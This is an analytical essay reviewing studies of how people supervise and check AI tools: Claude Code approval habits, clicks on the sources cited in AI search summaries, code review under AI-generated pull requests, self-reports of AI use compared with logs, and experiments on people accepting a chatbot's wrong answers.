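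By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn this off and let it approve its own actions. That earlier study, published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so they may not be supervising it less. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's prompt and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every step, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

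Giving up step-by-step approval may sacrifice little oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve when they are constantly asked for permission. Someone who lets the agent run and then reads the result supervises it more than someone who clicks "approve" forty times without reading. The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed by the rise in interruptions, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The same numbers support both accounts, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but about 91% of turns still run without interruption.

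Like an overall follow rate, an interruption rate doesn't show whether people step in when Claude is making a mistake. The reasons Anthropic lists for interruptions show this only in part. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which sounds like supervision. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

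There are other reasons to doubt that experience makes people better supervisors. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder projects, which need more human input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from everyone else from the start.

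People also seem to supervise agents less as the agents' work gets more complex. Of the actions agents took through Anthropic's interface for software developers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. The chats showed the opposite pattern, with users doing more as the stakes rose, but complex tasks aren't always important, and Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions to be irreversible.

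Some of the remaining oversight also depends on the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but the user still has to catch its confident mistakes.

On balance, experienced users of Claude Code seem to supervise differently, not just less. The evidence that they supervise better is thin, and it comes from programming, where people can run the code to see if it works. Someone who gives an agent a tax return or a legal letter has no equivalent test. Anthropic makes the product, holds the records and did the analysis in both studies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations through the programme that Shao and colleagues used, but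 it asked how much time agents save. The June study also excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, where we would expect the least supervision. Anthropic says these sessions account for a substantial share of activity.

### Opening the sources

AI search summaries let researchers measure checking more directly, because the summaries link to their sources and browsing records show who follows the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 American adults who agreed to share it. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits with a summary.

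*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same percentages, presumably from the same people, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds that the difference in clicking remained after controls for the kind of query. Neither analysis can show that the summaries caused people to click less, because nobody assigned them at random.

A rate of 1% is so low that people must be skipping many checks that would have been worthwhile, though some searches give little reason to read further, such as when someone looks up a film's release date and the summary gives the year she half remembered. Even people who open a cited page may not check the claim against it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, broke Google's summaries into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The quality of a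 source had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so a user who trusts a claim because it cites a respected website has checked much less than she might think.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) looked at Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of the summaries cited no source. Summaries without sources were more common when questions were longer, more complex and riskier. Even someone who checks more carefully when the stakes are high would have to start a new search to verify one of these summaries.

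People don't seem to check chatbots' references often. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of only about 12%. About 22% hovered over them, which can bring up a short preview. Satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate. So users who rework an assistant's answers over several turns may well never open its sources, since reworking gets them an answer that suits them better and checking might only confirm that the answer was fine.

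### Whether code review keeps up

Before a programmer's change goes into shared code, the programmer submits it as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this routine at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

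The company reached its target after ten months, when about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label. The number of requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. The median request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
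| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing overall, even though the share of requests that received written comments fell to 21%. There were 3.1 times as many requests, so the number with written comments rose by roughly two-thirds. The number that no human reviewed rose much faster, to about nine times its earlier level, so reviewers could have worked harder than before and still not kept up with the requests.

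This is good evidence that circumstances can limit oversight. The amount of code changed, but reviewers didn't trust AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI were no less likely to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. Late in the period, the company also began to route some requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline resulted from a management decision.

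The missing reviews did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether code is getting harder to maintain. Reviewers who approved a change without comment may also have read every line and found nothing wrong. The findings come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

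Public code shows a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or work on it. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests throughout the period, and the median gap for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once. It was only about 50% for this group before coding agents were used, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

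Elsewhere on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the rates are lower. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. People who commented were often telling the agent what to do next rather than assessing the code, so a count of human comments would overstate how much they checked. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, developers with little ownership of a project got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. The reverse was true when people worked without AI, which makes more sense because newcomers are more likely to misunderstand the code.

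*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That figure covers only code that somebody reviewed, so reviewers can spend longer on the AI-written changes they look at while more and more changes get no human review, which is close to what He and colleagues found.

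AI tools also help with the reviews people still do. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Most also said they checked whether AI-written review comments were valid. An AI summary may be the only practical way for a reviewer to get through twice as many requests as before. But if the summary leaves out a crucial line of code, the reviewer may approve the change without having seen that line.

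## Whether people's own accounts of their AI use match the record

Developers who approve a change after reading only an AI summary may know they skipped the code, or they may believe they reviewed it. Usage records don't show which, so researchers have to ask people about their AI use and compare the answers with measurements. They have done this for predictions made beforehand, judgements made during the work and memories a week later. People are often wrong, but many of their mistakes are about how fast or accurate the AI is, and some people are frank about how much it did for them.

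### Predicting how much one will use AI

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,691 American adults. The tasks were simple enough to do in under five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a misspelt word or writing a short thank-you message. In the first experiment, participants did four tasks with a chatbot just below the answer box, and they used it on 47% of them. A separate group, who only said how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33%. The gap was larger for the easier versions of the tasks, where participants used the chatbot on 38% and the separate group chose AI for 20%. For five of the tasks, an average of only 2.3% of people said they would use AI, yet between 21% and 54% of the people who did such tasks used it.

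Yu and colleagues used separate groups because someone who has just said she would do a sum herself might then do it herself to be consistent. But this design can show an error in the group's predictions, but not how many people misjudged themselves or by how much. The 14-point gap could mean that people unexpectedly turned to AI in 14 of every 100 cases, or that they did so in 30 and unexpectedly worked alone in 16.

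The actual error may also be smaller than the gap. Participants were asked what they preferred, and a person can prefer to write her own thank-you message while suspecting that she'll use a chatbot if one is on the screen. Yu and colleagues also counted a single prompt as AI use, although some participants were only double-checking an answer or curious about what the chatbot would write.

The second experiment, on how much time AI would save, had a clearer result. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

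| Average time per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving from AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed well, and their errors were almost all about the AI. Even the 7.5-second saving could have been due to chance, and on the easier versions AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 on the reply, although 41% of the prompts were copied from the instructions. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but a newer one wouldn't much reduce the time people spend typing and reading.

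AI made the tasks feel easier in this experiment, but by less than people predicted. Someone who uses it for a trivial sum may therefore find the task slightly easier, even if she doesn't save the time she expected. The reduction in effort is also uncertain, because people who chose to use AI in the first experiment reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone.

Experience with AI did not appear to correct such errors. In the third experiment, 592 people began by doing two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. They then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. People who had started alone used AI about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference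 arose because using AI increased later use, not because working alone reduced it. But the later tasks followed immediately, and Yu and colleagues accept that participants may just have carried on with what they were already doing. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts until the next day.

### Judging one's own performance with AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 for a large earlier sample who worked without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right.

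The researchers' second experiment doesn't support the title of Aalto University's news release about their work, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. This time they included a group without AI and offered everyone extra money for an accurate estimate. The AI group got 13.3 problems right and estimated 17.1, while the other group got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6, so both overestimated by nearly four. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reads the research as showing that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment, but that is true only of the comparison with the earlier sample. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise found no significant difference in how accurately people with and without AI predicted their test scores.

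In a questionnaire after the first experiment, the AI users estimated that they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI and that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 without them. ChatGPT averaged about 13.7 when Fernandes and colleagues ran it alone. So participants knew that much of their score came from the chatbot, and if anything they gave it too much credit. Their main mistake seems to have been overestimating how good it was at logic problems.

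Many were also open about how they had worked. When asked to describe their use of the chatbot, 59% gave answers that the researchers classed as showing high trust. They typically described copying in the questions and accepting the answers without much scrutiny. These people could tell that AI was doing the work but not how good the work was, which is a different failure from the unnoticed shift that Shaw and Nave describe.

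Participants also had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. A more exact measure is the chance that a person was more confident about one of their right answers than about one of their wrong ones, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the second experiment, this was 62% with AI and 61% without, so people who worked alone were about as bad at spotting their own mistakes.

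Without AI, weaker performers tend to be the most overconfident, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In a statistical model that separated general overconfidence from random errors of judgement, this effect appeared in the groups without AI but not in the groups with it. Koch attributes this to people judging themselves by the finished product, which AI makes similar for weak and strong performers. This is plausible, although the weakest AI users still overestimated their scores by more than the best ones did.

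In both experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI highly overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. But they were rating their own knowledge, so overconfidence might explain both the high ratings and the overestimates.

### Developers who felt faster

A trial of software developers found an even larger error. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

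Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The measured times came from the developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task, yet the developers were still wrong about how AI had changed the total. To know whether AI saved time on a task, a developer needs to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and nobody can observe both. Random assignment let Becker and colleagues compare similar groups of tasks, while each developer had to rely on an impression.

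The developers' impression may not have come from using the tools. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the study predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers seem to have held the same general expectation, and it changed by only four percentage points after months of contrary experience.

The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. It was a hard test for AI because the developers knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards. Most importantly, the tools date from February to June 2025, and were mainly Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

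METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR believes that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026 and that these estimates understate the speedup.

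Its main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. If that estimate was right, the experiment missed some of the largest savings, but the developer may have overestimated the time AI saves, as people did in the first trial. The experiment can't show which is true because those tasks never entered the data.

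Agents also made the time harder to report. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours a task had taken. The 2025 trial is not good evidence that AI slows programmers down today. Its finding about self-knowledge has held up better, because newer tools have made the work faster but people are no better at judging how long it would have taken without them. According to the automated summary attached to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the new data, the overall saving was 6%, and developers reported much more.

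### Liking the help and being in control of it

Feeling satisfied with an AI tool is a poor sign of being in charge of it. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding puzzles by moving cars aside to let a red one leave the board. With one form of help, participants clicked a button when they wanted the AI to make some moves. With the other, the AI stepped in whenever they had been idle for a length of time they had set beforehand. Participants had a budget of three dollars, and each second cost them one cent and each AI move five cents.

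Participants did about equally well with both, but they viewed the AI more favourably with the timer, even when they had little money left and even though they gave up direct control over when the AI acted. They still had a lot of control, though. They chose the waiting time and the number of moves, could reset the timer by moving a car, and could stop the AI once it had started. The AI was also a search program that always found the shortest solution, so they lost little by trusting it. If an assistant were sometimes wrong, people might like it less, or they might like it just as much while it did more harm.

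Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, push them towards values they don't hold, or lead them to act against their own values. In one of its hypothetical examples, which is similar to the graduate's letter, Claude drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications the applicant isn't sure of, and she sends it unchanged. Severe potential for harm was rare, from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for actions.

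Anthropic gauged users' opinions from conversations they had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or a script from Claude. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations well. Perhaps this is because people soon find out when a message has upset a relative, but can hold a false belief for a long time before anyone challenges it.

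The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and the comparison is between different conversations, so it doesn't show anyone changing their mind. Users may also be more likely to come back and mention what they did when it went badly. A thumbs up doesn't mean the user felt in charge. Many had asked Claude outright what they should do or told it to write something for them, then accepted the result with little resistance. Some who later regretted sending a message said "it wasn't me", which suggests they knew the words had come from Claude.

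### Remembering whose idea it was

That knowledge may not last. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each participant produced 40 ideas of a few words and then expanded each into a sentence. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, which gave four combinations. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether the idea, and then the wording, was their own or came with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

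| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

The paper also gives these results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, which sound more dramatic. For people who had worked entirely alone, 92.4% of answers were correct, or about 12 right for each wrong one. When the idea came from AI and the participant wrote the sentence, 37.7% were correct, or about 0.6 right for each wrong one. The odds were 95% lower, while the percentage correct was 55 points lower. For participants' own ideas in the AI's words, the odds were 86% lower and the percentage was 28 points lower.

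If people had forgotten where the ideas came from and guessed between the two possible answers, they should have been right about half the time. Instead, they were right 37.7% of the time and claimed the AI's idea as their own in the other roughly 60% of cases, so something must have led them to the wrong answer.

The most likely explanation is that people judge whose idea it was by the wording of the sentence. Psychologists who study source memory think that people seldom remember directly where an idea came from. They infer it from clues, such as the style of the text or a memory of the effort it took. In this experiment the researchers showed participants only the sentence, and many said that its style had helped them decide. Someone who recognises her own wording, and perhaps remembers struggling with it, will naturally assume that the idea was hers too. If she recognises the chatbot's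 wording, she may credit the chatbot with an idea that was her own.

This also explains why mixed work is the hardest to remember correctly. When one source supplied both the idea and the sentence, a person who remembers only who wrote the sentence can correctly infer who had the idea, but in mixed work that inference is always wrong. The 79.3% for work done entirely with AI may therefore include many lucky inferences. This account fits the researchers' statistical model, in which people remembered the source of an idea an estimated 39% of the time, compared with 62% for a sentence, and otherwise guessed. When guessing, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with wording.

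The participants had little sense of which of their memories were accurate. Their confidence averaged 80% for ideas they had taken from AI and written up themselves, and 85% for work that was entirely their own. In the mixed cases, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. They also overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

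The experiment probably exaggerates some of these errors and understates others. Showing the ideas again might have helped people remember them. But the task separated the idea from the sentence, and participants using AI could only paste in its words and delete parts of them. When the graduate and her assistant pass a draft back and forth, they may both change the same sentence several times, which would leave her with even fewer clues.

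If these results carry over to letters, the graduate would remember where each point came from best if she wrote everything herself, less well if she handed over the whole job, and least well if she and the assistant shared it. That would be some evidence against the idea that close collaboration keeps people in charge. An applicant who pasted in the advert and sent the result may well know at the interview that the points weren't hers, while one who worked through several drafts with the assistant might sincerely claim its best idea as her own.

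### Professionals' descriptions and the chat logs

The most direct test would compare what people say about their AI use with logs of their own chats. The closest large comparison comes from Anthropic, which used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals in 2025. 65% said AI mainly augmented their work, and 35% said it mainly automated it. In the company's records of Claude use, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation, so people seem to exaggerate their own part in the work.

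But the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of tasks. Suppose that 65 of every 100 professionals use AI mainly for augmentation, which makes up 60% of their tasks. The other 35 use it mainly for automation, and augmentation makes up 23% of their tasks. If everyone does the same number of tasks, augmentation will make up 47% of the tasks in the logs, even though all 100 have described their own use correctly.

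Anthropic offers five possible explanations for the difference, and three of them involve no mistake by the professionals:

- The interviewees may differ from the people in the logs.
- They may revise Claude's output after the chat ends.
- They may use other companies' AI tools for some of their tasks.

The first of these very likely matters. Anthropic found the interviewees through crowdwork platforms, and 16% of the general sample worked in computing or mathematics. About 40% of the conversations in its study of potentially harmful chats involved software development. Programmers often paste error messages back into the chat, which Anthropic's scheme counts as automation.

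The other two explanations are that people's reports may not match what they do, and that they may experience their AI use as more collaborative than it looks in the logs. Social pressure could add to the mismatch, since 69% of the general sample mentioned a stigma around using AI at work. Someone who worries about seeming lazy has a reason to say AI merely helps, even to an AI interviewer. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities from the innocent explanations.

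Whether the professionals seem to overstate or understate their part depends largely on who designed the categories used to code the logs. By Shao and colleagues' coding, the human led in 72% of Claude conversations and the AI worked largely or entirely alone in 18.2%. With equal partnerships included, around 80% would count as augmentation, which would reverse the result and make the professionals' 65% an understatement. The 72% is probably too high and comes from other users in a later period, so it doesn't prove the professionals right.

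Their reports about time deserve more suspicion. In the survey, 86% of the general sample said AI saves them time. Many of them may be right, but the developers in METR's first trial also believed AI had saved them time, when on average it had slowed them down.

The interviews with 125 people in creative jobs fit less well with the idea that users flatter themselves. All of them wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many admitted that AI had sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A musician hated to admit that the software had most of the control. Others described a different experience, including a gamebook writer who had rarely felt that the AI was making the creative decisions. Nobody checked these accounts against a record, and the artist's percentages are surely rough, but people have little reason to invent embarrassing admissions.

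These artists and musicians had noticed AI taking over decisions they wanted to make themselves, but they kept using it. Almost all of the creative professionals said it saved them time. One artist feared having to keep using it, and even sell AI-generated work, to make a living.

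## Whether users notice when the AI is wrong

Some artists and musicians told Anthropic that AI sometimes made their creative decisions, but recognizing this would not help them spot a factual error. Experiments have measured how often people catch planted errors.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little reasoning of one's own. They tested the idea in three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Each participant answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

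A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared with each question, and participants could use it freely or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference of only 12.9 percentage points. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone, and their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot had been wrong more often.

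The chatbot did less harm than the 79.8% figure suggests, because the planted answers were ones people tend to come up with themselves. On the questions where the chatbot was wrong, people who had it answered 31.5% correctly, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If that 14.3-point gap came entirely from the 53% of questions on which people consulted the chatbot, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they saw, but on that assumption they would have got only about 27 of those 80 questions right without the chatbot.

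Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and got the question right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time. Other accounts of this research cite the 73% figure, which includes a group who earned money for right answers and followed fewer wrong ones. Shaw and Nave count the 73.2% as surrender and the 19.7% as offloading, but they classify responses only by what people answered. Someone who thought hard about the bat and ball problem, wrongly arrived at 10 cents and found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered.

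### Time pressure, rewards and reasoning ability

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right.

| Experiment and group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination |
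|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

People under time pressure followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance. Rewards and feedback had a much clearer effect, more than doubling the rate at which people rejected wrong answers and slightly increasing how often they followed right ones. Even so, people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced rewards and feedback together, so it's unclear which mattered more. Feedback may have helped mainly by revealing that this chatbot was unreliable, and users of a better one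 would take much longer to learn that it makes mistakes.

Participants also took a two-minute reasoning test. In the pooled data, people who scored one standard deviation higher had 63% lower odds of adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had more than four times the odds of adopting one. But participants answered the trust questions after using the chatbot, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on it.

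### How weak checking can go with better results

Most participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet access to the chatbot still improved their results on average. In round figures from the first experiment, people got 46% of the questions right alone, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the questions, the accuracy of people with access is:

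71*p* + 31(1 − *p*)

Access to the chatbot raises average accuracy above the 46% people reach alone once the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time (about 36% using unrounded figures). The experimental chatbot was right about half the time, which puts average accuracy at 51%. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, average accuracy would be 67%, far better than working alone, although people would still accept most of the errors they saw. Someone who copied every answer from that chatbot without reading it would score 90%.

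The calculation assumes that people would treat a better chatbot as they treated this one. They would probably consult a better one more and question it less, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's errors are spread randomly across questions, and it leaves out the time people spend and what they might learn by working alone.

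Most importantly, the break-even calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong, so it had to be right 37.5% of the time to break even. If each mistake it caused did ten times as much harm as each mistake it prevented, it would have to be right about 86% of the time. An assistant might improve most of the engineering graduate's sentences but still do her more harm than good if it adds one false claim about her qualifications.

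People who are better at catching a chatbot's errors don't necessarily gain more from access to it. In the third experiment, the group without rewards got 42.4% of questions right alone, 68.5% with a correct chatbot and 30.7% with a wrong one. At those rates, the break-even point is about 31%, meaning access helps only if the chatbot is right more often than that. The group with rewards and feedback got 64.2%, 81.0% and 45.5%, which puts its break-even point at about 53%. This group rejected more errors, but it did so well alone that a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped, and its overall accuracy with access was 63.3%. People under time pressure did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, yet they averaged 38.9% with access and 32.6% without. The break-even points are rough because these two experiments measured each person's accuracy alone with only one question.

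### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and always let them say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

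In the first of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the chatbot. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% without AI and 3% with it. When the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, 1% of answers were "I don't know", compared with 35% when there was no advice.

Wrong advice also replaced some right answers. Where no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. The share of correct answers could not have fallen if the advice had affected only people who would otherwise have declined to answer. In the experiment that asked about confidence, the average rating was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

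Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first experiment with payments, this made little difference to how often people declined. When a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, people with access to AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They also asked for advice less often. But people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments, so the gap remained large.

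With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. When money was at stake, people with AI reported an average confidence of about 74, so answering made sense given what they believed, but they were right only 17% of the time. Their main mistake was trusting the advice. People without AI also guessed too readily. With money at stake, their confidence averaged 38, yet they declined only 21% of the questions.

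A stronger chatbot would have helped with most of these questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried three newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered five of the six correctly, but all three failed on the sixth, about the vehicle a character drives. To a user, a false answer to the sixth question can look just like a true answer to the others.

### Whether expertise helps

Experts should be better at rejecting wrong answers because they can check them against what they know. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of whether AI helps experts find other people's errors. The experiment, run in 2024, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science paper and look for mistakes in its code and data.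 Some teams had no AI, and some used ChatGPT however they liked. The rest had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, while the difference in minor errors could be due to chance. In focus groups, members of the AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their measured times did not clearly differ from those of the teams without AI. METR's first trial with software developers found a similar mismatch between perceived and measured speed.

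These teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a current model would probably find many of the errors itself. The result is still informative about people, because the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than the teams without AI, even though they could have ignored a weak assistant and worked the same way. Perhaps they spent too long writing prompts, or searched less carefully once ChatGPT had reported no problem, but the experiment doesn't show which.

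Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested more directly whether experts correct a wrong answer less often when they think it came from AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. In some cases the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, and in others the student had only one and deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

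When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up about 1.6 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.4 for those who thought it came from a colleague. The difference was roughly 14%, or 22% in the researchers' regression analysis. When the mark was too high, believing it came from AI made no clear difference. A general tendency to defer to AI would have affected both cases, so teachers may have found a strict AI more believable than a generous one.

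Lack of knowledge can't explain much of this, because the teachers only had to count the correct answers. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the low mark were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, so the AI label added a fairly small error to a larger one. Teachers also rated the AI grader as less able and less fair than the human grader, so a low opinion of AI evidently doesn't guarantee close scrutiny of its work. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology.

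Doctors can also miss an AI's errors. In two experiments described by the digital health site DHInsights, an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond well to a treatment and those who would not. Doctors kept judging the treatment by these labels after seeing results that contradicted them, even when the treatment did nothing. They seemed no better at spotting the error than members of the public in an earlier study.

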